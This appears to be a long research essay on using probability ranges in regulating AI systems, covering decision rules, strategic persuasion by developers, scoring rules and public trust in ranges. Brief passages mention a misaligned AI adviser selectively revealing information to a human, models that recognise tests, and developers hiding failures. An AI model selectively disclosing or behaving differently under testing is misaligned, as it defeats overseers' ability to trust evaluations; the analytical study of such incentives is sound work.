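In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue that people who use probability ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that allow, but do not require, someone to refuse both bets. They add that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that people can compare any two goods, which seems too strong.

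A regulator can avoid most of the problem by judging related decisions together. Buying the fallback and connecting the system is worth 1 at every *p*, while doing neither is worth 0, so even the permissive rules exclude doing neither when the regulator compares whole plans. This works only if the regulator knows in advance which decisions are coming.

### Plans the worst-case rule abandons

A regulator who uses the worst-case rule to judge whole plans may not want to carry out the plan they chose. Suppose 86 percent of submitted systems are safe, and half of developers publish a list of ten passes. As in the earlier publishing example, the regulator knows that one of two patterns holds, but not which. Either 99 percent of the systems with published lists are safe and 73 percent of the others are, or the percentages are swapped.

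Before seeing what a particular developer does, the regulator considers a plan to give every system a restricted release. The plan is worth 2.5 × 0.86 − 2 = 0.15 under either pattern, and no other plan has a better worst case. After the developer publishes, the probability that its system is safe ranges from 0.73 to 0.99. A restricted release now has a worst-case value of 2.5 × 0.73 − 2 = −0.175, so the regulator holds the system back. If the developer had stayed silent, the range and the decision would have been the same, so the regulator was certain to abandon the plan.

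The regulator would hold back no matter what they learned, so by the consistency principle used earlier to argue for a single probability, they should have held back from the start. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) explains that people who allow for severe uncertainty in their choices have to give up one of two standard requirements. The worst-case rule can rank every pair of options but breaks a requirement closely related to the consistency principle. Rules such as maximality can keep that requirement but leave some pairs of options unranked.

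The regulator has three ways to become consistent, and each has a cost:

- They can commit to the plan, although their own rule will tell them to hold back when the time comes.
- They can foresee the change and avoid learning whether the developer published, even though the information is free.
- They can treat it as possible that only 73 percent of systems are safe in both groups, and hold back from the start. This ignores the fact that 86 percent of all submitted systems are safe.

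Committing to the plan seems best for a regulator who judges many systems. If the 86 percent figure is right, restricted release gains an average of 0.15 per system whichever pattern holds, and a regulator who changes course every time gains nothing. The argument is weaker for a single decision made without a reliable figure. Hill thinks such difficulties matter less than the inability of single probabilities to handle severe uncertainty.

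### Higher stakes, wider range

With a single fixed range, the worst-case rule uses the same probabilities for a trivial decision as for a grave one. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) proposes that the more people have at stake, the more confident they should be in a probability judgement before relying on it. In its example, a governor accepts an estimate of at most 1 in 100,000 when deciding about a factory, but is not sure enough of that estimate to use it for a decision about genetically modified crops, where the consequences could be graver.

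Hill represents a person's beliefs as a series of credal sets, each inside the next. The person is most confident in the judgements that hold throughout the largest sets. A separate function, the "cautiousness coefficient", assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. Hill's approach works with several decision rules. The worst-case version evaluates each option by its lowest expected value over the set assigned to that option's own stakes.

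In the testing example, the smaller set could be 0.92 to 0.99, which assumes that the developer ran at most twelve tests. The larger set could be 0.50 to 0.99, which also allows for the unlikely case of an unlimited search. A restricted release can lose only 2, so the regulator might evaluate it with the smaller set, which gives a worst case of 0.30. A full release can lose 20, so they use the larger set, which gives a worst case of −9.5. The regulator therefore chooses a restricted release. They would have held back if they had applied the ordinary worst-case rule to the larger set.

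Hill's proposal does not require the regulator to widen a range without new evidence, the irrational step described in the previous section. The regulator holds both sets all along, and the stakes determine only which one they use. However, the price someone will pay for a bet, per dollar at stake, can then depend on the bet's size. In Hill's example, an urn holds a hundred balls, at least ten of them black. A person might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket worth $1 million if the next ball is black, but much more than 10 cents for a ticket worth $1. Hill shows that such a person need not accept any combination of bets that guarantees a loss.

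The approach also separates evidence from caution, which an ordinary range can mix together. If an overseer reports 0.92 to 0.99, readers may not know whether the overseer has evidence against an unlimited search or is just willing to ignore the possibility. Hill would have experts provide the nested sets and policymakers decide how cautious to be. So the overseer could report both ranges, state which selection rules each one covers, and let the regulator choose between them.

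Climate scientists already report how sure they are of each probability judgement, as well as the judgement itself. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes their estimates of climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They consider a figure between 2.5 and 4°C likely, with high confidence, and one below 5°C very likely, but with only medium confidence.

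Someone still has to decide how much is at stake and how much confidence that requires. The answer can also depend on how the regulator divides up a decision. A regulator who approved a release in twenty small stages, considering each one separately, might never use the larger set of probabilities meant for high-stakes decisions, even though the stages would add up to a full release.

### When a rule permits everything

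The opposite complaint is that maximality permits too many choices. DiGiovanni uses a rule of this kind, with a pause in AI development as the example. Under this rule, two options are incomparable if one is better under some distributions in the set and the other is better under others. If the probability that a pause would reduce the risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, a person may support a pause, oppose it or do neither.

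Critics object that someone with a single probability of exactly 0.5 would have the same freedom, so the range adds nothing to the decision. The verdict also doesn't reflect that the range lies mostly above one half, which is part of what the range was meant to convey. The regulator has the same problem, because maximality permits all three options on 0.50 to 0.99 and would also permit them on 0 to 1. Any work the overseer did to raise the lower end from 0 to 0.50 made no difference to what the regulator may do.

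DiGiovanni answers that any rule for averaging the set, or for picking a point inside it, would bring back the arbitrary precision that the range was meant to avoid. Being unable to compare two options also differs from being indifferent between them. A regulator who was indifferent between a restricted release and holding back would choose the release if it became worth 0.01 more, but a regulator with the range 0.50 to 0.99 could still choose either.

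DiGiovanni accepts that this has drastic consequences, for example for research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm that untrustworthy AI systems can do. In a rough model of this research's long-run effects, lowering the assumed value of a future run by well-meaning humans from 2 to 0.2 changes the estimated benefit from 0.0058 to −0.0122. DiGiovanni considers both assumptions defensible and concludes that people who consider only the overall good of everyone affected have no reason to prefer such research to doing nothing. Vasco Grilo (2026), in a post also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, is unconcerned by this conclusion because it relies on ranges, which Grilo, like Elga, rejects.

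A regulator does not have to go that far. They can often ask how many tests the developer ran, whereas nobody can find out now how the distant future will turn out. They can also set a default and depart from it only if another option is better under every distribution, which is roughly what the economist Truman Bewley proposed. If the default is to hold back, the regulator holds back when the range is 0.50 to 0.99 and must choose some kind of release when it is 0.92 to 0.99. But if the system is already in full release and the default is to leave it there, it stays there on both ranges. Maximality with a default therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from the default, and the regulator has to justify the choice of default separately.

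### A language model that commits only when its range allows

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) applied interval dominance to the answers of language models in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They used three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. For each model they trained five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, using different settings and different random samples of the same training data. Each adapter gives a probability for every possible answer, and the lowest and highest of the five probabilities for an answer form its range.

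The model gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Every adapter, and every weighted average of the adapters, then gives that answer the highest probability. Otherwise the model lists the answers it could not exclude. For open-ended questions, the method groups answers that mean the same thing. To allow for answers the model never wrote out, it adds their total probability to the upper end of every range.

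On multiple-choice questions, the models committed 73 to 91 percent of the time, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were correct. They committed less often when the evidence was bad. On CoQA, a set of open-ended questions about short passages, they committed on 31 to 48 percent of questions when given the right passage and on 4 to 8 percent when given a wrong one.

Much of the benefit comes from using several adapters rather than from keeping their probabilities as a range. The researchers also averaged the five adapters into a single probability and had each method answer the 80 percent of CoQA questions it was most confident about. For Gemma, one of the three models, accuracy was 85.0 percent with the range, 84.5 percent with the average, and 79.5 percent for the original model. On another set of questions, the average did slightly better than the range. The range does provide a way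 to decide when to answer without choosing a confidence threshold. But choosing the number of adapters has a similar effect to choosing a threshold, because extra adapters can only widen the ranges. Someone has to make that choice, just as an overseer has to decide which selection rules to include.

Manchingal and colleagues also describe a version for cases where mistakes are costly. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ (the Greek letter kappa) and no answer 0, the worst-case rule says to answer when

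lowest probability of the answer ≥ κ ÷ (1 + κ)

If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit from a right one, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, as in the full release of an unsafe system, the threshold is about 0.952.

The range reflects only how much the five adapters disagree. They are built on the same underlying model and can share its errors, so their agreement does not show that an answer is safe to act on. Gemma committed on 97 percent of harmful requests and 38 percent of ordinary ones, because its safety training had taught every adapter to refuse the harmful ones. The experiments with wrong passages also did not test evidence selected to persuade. If a reporter chose a true but misleading passage, all five adapters might favour the same wrong answer, and the model would commit to it.

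## What a strategic reporter can gain from each form of report

A developer that knows how a regulator will use its report can choose its tests and disclosures to influence the decision. If the regulator acts on a single probability, the developer wants that number to be just above the approval threshold. If the regulator acts on a range, some developers gain by narrowing it and others by widening it.

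### Landing just above the threshold

Economists call this problem *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender designs a test, knowing what the receiver will do at each possible posterior. The receiver sees the result, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. In the standard version, the sender publicly commits to a test and cannot hide the outcome. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) examines the case where the sender tests in private and chooses what to disclose.

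In their example, half of all products are good. A buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 3 from a bad one, so buying makes sense only if the product is good with probability at least 0.75. If the seller had to run one public test, its best choice would be one that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. Two thirds of products would then pass, and three quarters of those would be good, which is just enough for the buyer to accept them.

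Now suppose the seller tests in private. It can always run one test, and after each test there is an even chance that it can run another. It picks a stricter test, which a bad product has only a one-in-five chance of passing on each attempt, repeats it as often as it can, and shows the buyer a pass if it gets one. A buyer who took a pass at face value would have a posterior of 0.83. But the retries bring the share of bad products with a pass back up to a third, so a buyer who allows for hidden attempts arrives at exactly 0.75 and buys. The seller does as well as it would have with the public test.

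The buyer's 0.75 is correct, but the buyer gains nothing on average, because the loss of 3 on each bad product cancels the gains on three good ones. Refusing every product would have been worth the same. Arieli and Stewart prove a general version of this result for senders who can always run at least one test, provided the receiver has a response, such as refusal, that the sender does not prefer to the outcomes it is aiming for. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) puts a misaligned AI adviser in the sender's place and examines how much value a human can keep when the adviser chooses what to reveal for its own ends.

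The threshold also affects who applies. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a regulator who sets a threshold for statistical significance while anticipating which applicants will find it worth submitting data. They check the model against drug approvals. In the testing example, a developer that knows its system is unsafe has a 0.6 percent chance of ten passes out of ten, so it will apply only if approval is worth more than about 165 times the cost of applying. If the regulator also accepts nine passes, the developer will apply if approval is worth more than about 22 times that cost.

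Penalties can reduce the incentive to exaggerate. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates a company that must declare how people will use its AI system before a regulator certifies it. The system fails more often in some settings than in others, so the company can improve its chances by overstating use in the safer ones. With no penalty, the company told the truth in only 2.4 percent of 500 simulated cases, and the rate of certification unsupported by the real mix of uses was 45.7 percent. A penalty for misstating the mix cut that rate to 1.2 percent, and doubling the penalty cut it to 0.2 percent, about the same as with truthful declarations. Complete truthfulness would sometimes have required a far larger penalty, because a tiny exaggeration was enough to cross the certification threshold. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) found in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions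 through Data Poisoning* that removing a few observations can also reverse a Bayesian decision.

### Widening a range on purpose

*Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) studies a sender who deliberately makes evidence hard to interpret. The receiver reapplies the worst-case rule after seeing the sender's message.

In their example, a company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. The brand-name drug always works, but the generic may not. The table uses invented numbers to show each drug's value to the physician, minus its cost.

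| | Generic works (probability 0.7) | Generic fails (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe brand-name drug | 4 | 4 |
| Prescribe generic | 10 | 0 |

With no further information, the generic is worth 7 on average, so the physician prescribes it. Using ordinary persuasion, the company could commission a study that gives a bad result whenever the generic fails, and also in two out of seven cases when it works. After a bad result, the probability that the generic fails would be 0.6, and the two drugs would be worth the same to the physician. If the physician favours the company in a tie, the company would get the prescription half the time.

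The company can do better by being vague. Suppose the study finds out for certain whether the generic works, and reports the answer as A or B. The company has a third party decide which letter means "works" by drawing from an urn whose contents nobody knows. When the physician sees A, the generic certainly works under one code and certainly fails under the other, so her probability that it works goes from exactly 0.7 to a range from 0 to 1. The worst-case value of the generic is now 0, so she prescribes the brand-name drug. Her range widens in the same way if she sees B, as in other cases of dilation, and she again prescribes the brand-name drug. The company gets every prescription, and the average value to the physician falls from 7 to 4.

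A company would probably not use a secret code, but Beauchêne and colleagues suggest that it could report data while staying vague about how it generated them, which would leave the physician unsure how to interpret them. They prove that a sender can always get its favourite action in this way if that action also has the best worst case for the receiver. In *A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion* (Cheng, 2021), the sender has even more freedom, because it can turn any posterior that ordinary evidence could produce into any range that contains it.

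A physician who foresaw all this would prefer not to see the study. The company can sometimes overcome this reluctance by mixing the vague study with an ordinary one useful enough to make the package worth reading.

### Keeping to a plan made in advance

The physician can also protect herself by choosing a plan before she sees the letter. Always prescribing the generic is worth 7 on average under either code, and always prescribing the brand-name drug is worth 4. Prescribing the generic after A and the brand-name drug after B is worth 8.2 under one code but 2.8 under the other. Always prescribing the generic has the best worst case. If she keeps to that plan, the vague study gets the company no prescriptions, while the ordinary study gets it half of them.

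Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, proves that this protection is general. If the sender and the receiver both use the worst-case rule, and the receiver keeps to the plan that looked best in advance, the sender can't gain more from ambiguity than from ordinary persuasion. The proof has two steps:

1. The receiver's plan has the best worst case across all the tests that might have produced the message. By a standard theorem about such problems, it is also a best response to one particular test in that set, which may be a mixture of the others with known probabilities.
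2. The sender could have used that test openly and the receiver would have followed the same plan. The sender's payoff would have been at least as high as its worst-case payoff from being vague.

Much depends on whether people keep to such plans. Cheng cites an experiment by Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva that used an ambiguous signal of this kind. A majority of participants decided as plan-keepers would. That is encouraging, but a regulator under public pressure after a worrying message is in a different position from a laboratory participant.

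The proof also assumes that the sender cares only about its own worst case. A sender who gives some weight to better cases can gain from ambiguity even against a plan-keeper. But *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) proves that the sender can't gain this way if the receiver has only two actions. This protects a regulator who can only approve or reject, but may not protect one who can also choose a restricted release.

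Such a gain can also benefit the receiver. In one of their examples, a bank regulator designs a stress test for investors that may be fully informative or worthless. Both sides prefer the informative test, but if investors trusted the test too much, a bad result would drive them into speculation that the regulator wants to prevent. Investors who dislike ambiguity give extra weight to the possibility that the test is worthless, so the regulator can use the informative test 78 percent of the time instead of 75, which leaves both sides slightly better off. If investors consider only the worst case, however, the regulator can get close to its best outcome while leaving them no better off than if it had told them nothing.

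Cheng's proof makes two other assumptions that matter for an overseer of AI systems. Both sides share a single prior, and the sender cannot choose which test produces the message. *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (Cheng, 2025) extends the result to a shared range of priors, but only for two possible states and two actions, and leaves larger problems open. A developer usually knows how it selected its results. Cheng and colleagues find that when the receiver keeps to a plan and knows that the sender has this information, the sender gains nothing from ambiguity, even if it is less cautious than the receiver.

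### Who benefits when the regulator cannot decide

A developer seeking approval for a new system gains little from reporting a wide range if the regulator acts on the lower end. With the payoffs used earlier, such a regulator would hold the system back if the range were 0.50 to 0.99, and would allow a restricted release only if the lower end were at least 0.8. A developer that shows ten passes whenever it has at least ten can reach that threshold by proving that it ran no more than 13 tests, which raises the lower end to about 0.86. Proving a limit of 14 would raise it only to 0.78, which is too low. The same incentive can lead to full disclosure in the classic disclosure games that Ali and colleagues describe.

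The developer may still disclose only enough to meet the threshold. Once it has proved that it ran at most 13 tests, it gains nothing from admitting to exactly 13, because the regulator would have to know it ran only ten to allow a full release. The developer may also find disclosure too expensive. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can still occur with some costs, but not if certain senders would do worse by paying to disclose than by revealing the worst possible news for free. A developer with a safe system but valuable trade secrets in its test logs could be in that position. Its system would stay off the market, and the regulator could not distinguish the developer from one hiding failures.

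Under the earlier rule, the regulator departs from a default only when another option is better at every probability in the range. The reporter's incentive is therefore reversed for a system already in use if the default is to keep it in use.

| Probability that the system is safe | New system, held back by default | System in full release, left there by default |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | Held back | Withdrawn |
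| 0.50 to 0.99 | Held back | Stays in full release |
| 0.92 to 0.99 | Restricted or full release | Stays in full release |
| Exactly 0.99 | Full release | Stays in full release |

In this example, the developer of a system already in use can exploit a range more easily than a point verdict. Ten passes from an unknown number of tests move the regulator from the first row to the second, which doesn't help the developer of a new system but prevents the withdrawal of one already in use, even though the passes may be worthless as evidence. The developer of the system in use has no reason to show the full log, because three failures would put the probability below 0.5 and the regulator would withdraw the system. A regulator who trusted the developer 90 percent and acted on the single posterior of 0.86 would at least have cut the system back to a restricted release.

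A competitor can benefit from the opposite default. A regulator who thinks a new system is safe with probability 0.86 allows a restricted release. A rival that could widen this estimate to a range from 0.73 to 0.99 would get the regulator to hold the system back, as the brand-name company did with the generic. The rival would only need to supply evidence that the regulator could not interpret but felt unable to ignore, without having to show that the system was unsafe.

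Cheng and colleagues prove a result that distinguishes these cases. Their sender wants any action except the default, as a lobbyist who opposes the status quo does, and their receiver abandons the default only when confident enough that another action is right. Suppose one of the receiver's actions is safe, meaning it has the same value whatever the truth. If the safe action is the default, ambiguity never helps the sender against a receiver who decides afresh after each message. If the safe action is one the sender wants, ambiguity helps against any such receiver who is cautious enough. Against a receiver who keeps to a plan, ambiguity can help the sender even if the default is safe, when there are three or more actions. A regulator who can only approve a new system or hold it back, where holding back is worth 0 in every case, is protected from a vague applicant whether or not the regulator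 keeps to a plan. The physician who decided afresh was not protected from the brand-name company, because her safe option was the company's own drug.

### What a commitment protects against, and its price

A regulator who commits to a decision rule before reports arrive can keep a late, ambiguous report from changing the outcome. A receiver who keeps to such a rule never ends up worse off than with no communication, judged by the standard they used when choosing the rule. A receiver who decides afresh after reports arrive can end up worse off, as the physician did.

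Commitment can also help a regulator who uses point verdicts. In the product example, if the buyer credibly announced that they would buy only at a posterior of at least 0.95, the seller's best test would pass every good product and about 5 percent of bad ones. The buyer would then gain an average of 0.42 per product instead of nothing. This works because the buyer commits before the seller chooses its test. Arieli and Stewart cite research, beginning with Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in 2004, on when a receiver gains nothing from commitment if the sender's evidence already exists.

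To keep the promise, the buyer has to refuse a product with a posterior of 0.9, even though buying it would be worth 0.6 on average. If the seller expects the buyer to give in, the seller will go back to a test that produces a posterior of 0.75. Real tests are also too noisy to separate good products from bad ones this cleanly, and a strict rule will reject many safe systems, as the rule requiring ten passes out of ten does.

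Plans also depend on what the regulator believed when making them. The earlier plan to give every new system a restricted release yields a net gain if 86 percent are safe, but loses 0.125 per system if only 75 percent are. A regulator that had committed to approving any system with ten passes out of ten, and then learned that new models recognise the tests, would have to break its promise or approve systems on evidence it no longer believed. It could write exceptions into the rule, but developers and their rivals could dispute each one whenever they would benefit from delay.

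## Whether a range can be checked and understood

A regulator who commits in advance to acting on an overseer's ranges needs a way to tell good ranges from bad ones. Anyone can check a forecaster's record of single probabilities against what happened, but an overseer who reports a wide enough range can never be wrong. Critics also worry that readers will ignore most of a range and act on one number from it.

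### Grading a single probability

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happened. According to *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a rule is *proper* if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability of the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. The standard example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score:

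penalty = (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the system is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Suppose the overseer assigns probability 0.86 to the system being safe, the posterior from trusting the developer 90 percent.

| Forecast | Penalty if safe | Penalty if unsafe | Average penalty, given a belief of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.120 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.137 |
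| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |

The honest forecast has the lowest average penalty. This depends on squaring the distance between forecast and outcome. If the penalty were the distance itself, the overseer would expect a penalty of 0.24 from reporting 0.86 and 0.14 from reporting 1, and so would do best by exaggerating.

Bets are a less reliable way to find out what someone believes than the Brier score, which involves no customer whose beliefs the forecaster could exploit. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) describe a bookmaker who thinks an event has probability 0.50 but expects the customer to think it has probability 0.75. The bookmaker announces a price of 0.70, hoping to sell at a profit.

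Grading has limits even for single numbers. It needs an outcome. A regulator may learn that a system was unsafe when it causes harm, but a year without harm doesn't prove that it was safe. Scores also depend on how hard the cases are. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System*, about an early diagnostic program, warns that the probabilities for a disease can score badly just because its symptoms are not clear-cut and many of the probabilities are therefore near 0.5. An overseer who took on the most puzzling AI systems would score worse than a colleague who took the easy ones.

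### Never being wrong

If we grade a range by whichever end turns out closer to the outcome, an overseer could get a perfect record by reporting 0 to 1 for every system without reading any of the evidence. The penalty under this rule is (1 − upper end)² if the system is safe and (lower end)² if it is unsafe. A range of 0.50 to 0.99 therefore gets a penalty of 0.0001 if the system is safe and 0.25 if it is unsafe, while a range of 0 to 1 gets 0 in both cases.

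Checking many ranges together has the same weakness. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a set of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If an overseer reports 0.50 to 0.99 for each of a hundred systems, between 50 and 99 of them should turn out to be safe. This test is lenient, but the overseer could fail it. Höltgen notes that a forecaster who reports 0 to 1 every time always passes, since for a hundred systems that predicts only that between 0 and 100 are safe.

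To fix this, Seidenfeld and colleagues try adding the width of the range to the penalty. The range 0.25 to 0.75 then gets a penalty of 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whatever happens, while a forecast of exactly 0.5 gets 0.25. Someone who sincerely holds the range would therefore get a lower penalty by pretending to have a precise opinion.

A lighter penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose we multiply the width by some number *w* before adding it. The range 0 to 1 then always gets *w*, and a forecast of exactly 0.5 always gets 0.25. If *w* is below 0.25, a forecaster who believes 0.5 should report 0 to 1. If it is above 0.25, a forecaster with no idea should report 0.5. If it is exactly 0.25, both reports get the same score, so neither forecaster gains by being honest.

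Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the problem is general: no continuous scoring rule that produces a single number is strictly proper for ranges. We can see why by plotting each report as a point on a graph, with its penalty if the system is safe on one axis and its penalty if the system is unsafe on the other. As a precise forecast moves from 0 to 1, its point traces a curve, because lowering one penalty raises the other. Any range also has to go somewhere on the graph:

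- If it is on the curve, it has the same penalties as some precise forecast, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one to the other.
- If it is above the curve, some precise forecast does better whatever happens, and nobody should report the range.
- If it is below the curve, the range does better than some precise forecast whatever happens, and nobody should report that forecast.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show in *Scoring imprecise credences* that small adjustments don't avoid the result. Infinite penalties for some reports don't help, and letting the penalty jump at a few places doesn't either, because the penalty would have to jump almost everywhere.

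### Giving up part of the ideal

One solution, from Seidenfeld and colleagues, is to score the lower and upper ends of the range separately, using a different version of the Brier score for each. For a lower end of *r*, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the system is safe and 1 + *r*² if it is unsafe. The extra 1 makes the penalty larger when the system is unsafe, so a forecaster who uses the worst-case rule calculates the expected penalty from the lowest probability of safety in their range. If that probability is 0.50, the expected penalty is 1 + *r*² − *r*, which is smallest when *r* is 0.50. The score for the upper end works in the same way.

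The two scores must stay separate. If we add them, the range 0 to 1 always gets 2 and a forecast of exactly 0.5 always gets 1.5, so the ignorant forecaster again has a reason to fake precision. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore compare forecasters on the first score and use the second only to break ties. This rewards honesty, but it would be a strange way to rank overseers, because a tiny advantage at one end would outweigh any difference at the other.

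Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would require only that a rational person's own range look acceptable by the chosen score, even if other reports look equally good. But they prove that any such score meeting a few further conditions, such as rewarding beliefs closer to the truth, must grade each range as if it were a single probability within it. If that probability is the midpoint, the range 0 to 1 gets the same grade as 0.5. They admit that this makes the score useless for finding out what someone believes.

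A range could also be scored by the decisions it leads to. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) score a forecast by the losses of a person who uses the worst-case rule to choose an action from it. With the payoffs used earlier, the regulator holds the system back whenever the lower end is below 0.8, so the ranges 0 to 1 and 0.50 to 0.99 get the same score. To distinguish them, the overseer would also have to serve someone with lower stakes, who would act at a probability of 0.4. This matches a result in the paper that the correct set of probabilities does better than any given rival in at least one decision problem. For single probabilities, good decisions and accurate estimates of loss go together, but the paper finds that the range that leads to the best decisions can still understate the losses that follow from them.

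*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) has the decision-maker use a random weight to grade a range. Suppose the overseer reports a range of 0.50 to 0.99 to a regulator. The regulator draws a weight at random, say 0.3 on the lower end, and finds the best action for a probability of 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.843. The overseer's payment is a share of what that action turns out to be worth. If the overseer knew the weight beforehand, they could report just the single number it led to, but because any weight is possible, they have to report both ends honestly.

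This scheme is ingenious, but its assumptions are demanding. Overseers must evaluate their own prospects using whatever weights the regulator draws, which a cautious person might refuse to do. Each probability must also have a different best action. A regulator with three options would do the same thing at 0.50 as at 0.60, so an overseer would lose nothing by confusing the two.

*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, instead uses an ordinary score for single probabilities and asks which forecasts a person would consider permissible. The answer depends on the person's decision rule. Suppose an overseer's credal set contains only 0.5 and 0.99, one for each selection rule. Under E-admissibility, the overseer would permit only those two forecasts. Under maximality, they would also permit every forecast in between. Under the worst-case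 rule with the Brier score, they would permit only 0.5, as would someone whose range is 0 to 1. The regulator would therefore have to know an overseer's decision rule to interpret their answers.

A different kind of range is much easier to grade. During the COVID-19 pandemic, teams of modellers sent the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub intervals for quantities such as deaths and hospital admissions. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, gives the score that the organisers used:

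penalty = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value missed the interval

From November 2021, the organisers used an average of such scores to select the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks for their combined forecast. For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the result falls outside the range adds 20 to the penalty. Suppose an overseer predicts between 1 and 50 failures in a system's next hundred tasks. The penalty is 49, the width of the range, whether there are 5 failures or 40. A bolder overseer who predicts between 1 and 10 gets a penalty of 9 if there are 5 failures and 609 if there are 40. Predicting 0 to 100 always gives a penalty of 100, so an overseer can't avoid a penalty by choosing a range that is certain to contain the result.

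The score works because the number of failures can fall inside or outside the interval. A claim that a system is "safe" is either true or false, so the overseer would have to turn it into a prediction about something that can be counted. The tasks would also have to come from ordinary use, since a system that recognises tests could make the bold overseer look right.

### Checking the range against an audit

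Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think accuracy is the wrong reason to use ranges. People with very different amounts of evidence about a coin can all give heads a probability of 0.5 and be equally accurate about the next toss. On this view, a grader should ask whether the evidence justified the range.

A regulator can sometimes check an overseer's range over selection rules against the facts, because the developer followed some rule and an audit may reveal it. Suppose the overseer reported a range of 0.92 to 0.99, assuming that the developer ran at most 12 tests and showed ten passes whenever it could. If the audit shows that the developer ran 15 tests, the correct posterior was 0.71, which the overseer wrongly excluded. A range of 0.50 to 0.99 would have included it. The regulator can check this as soon as the audit is done, without waiting to find out whether the system is safe.

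The regulator would still have to record width separately, because a range of 0 to 1 would pass every audit. *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for machine-learning models that express uncertainty, similarly measures how often a model's credal set contains the true probabilities and, separately, how tight the set is. The first measurement requires data for which the true probabilities are known, and such data are rare. An audit of the developer would supply equivalent data, at least for an overseer who accepts the assumed prior and pass rates.

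Coverage and average width can't be used together to rank overseers unless someone decides how much width is worth one missed case. But a regulator could see at once that an overseer with perfect coverage and an average width of 1 had provided no useful information. Audits would also need to cover a random sample of developers, because if they covered only those already under suspicion, the overseer's record would be selected evidence too.

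### What readers do with a range

Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read news-style texts on subjects including climate change and immigration. Some versions expressed uncertainty about a figure in words and others gave a numerical range. Numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing opinions on a subject affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

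Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result from a larger experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They showed 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

People can react to a range in opposite ways, which an average may not show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes a series of studies in which officials gave ranges for environmental health risks. Across the studies, between 25 and 49 percent of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In one study, about 40 percent did not think the government was telling the truth. The review also covers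 small focus groups on breast cancer screening, in which a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust, while women with more education generally wanted patients to see it.

These results suggest that an overseer can publish a range without losing most readers' trust. But infection rates are an imperfect comparison. A range around an infection rate mostly reflects the difficulty of measurement, while a range of 0.50 to 0.99 implies that a named company might have hidden its failures. The company would probably object, and readers who trust it might blame the overseer.

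A reader can trust both ends of a range and still not use it properly, acting instead on a single number in between. Experts sometimes do this on purpose. The developers of the early diagnostic program turned doctors' ranges into single probabilities so that they could apply the Brier score. They also cited a proof that, for a model of their kind, a single average value was enough to process a case.

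The trust experiments don't show whether ordinary readers prefer a range's midpoint or its worse end, but the choice can determine what a regulator does. With the payoffs used earlier, a full release requires a probability of about 0.973 and a restricted release requires 0.8.

| Reported range | Reader uses the worse end | Reader uses the midpoint | Reader uses the better end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.99 | Hold back | Hold back | Full release |
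| 0.73 to 0.99 | Hold back | Restricted release | Full release |
| 0.92 to 0.99 | Restricted release | Restricted release | Full release |

The midpoint of a range implies a particular level of trust in the developer, so it isn't neutral. For the range 0.50 to 0.99, the midpoint is 0.745, which is the posterior of someone who trusted the developer about 77 percent before seeing the ten passes. A developer would presumably quote the last column in its publicity.

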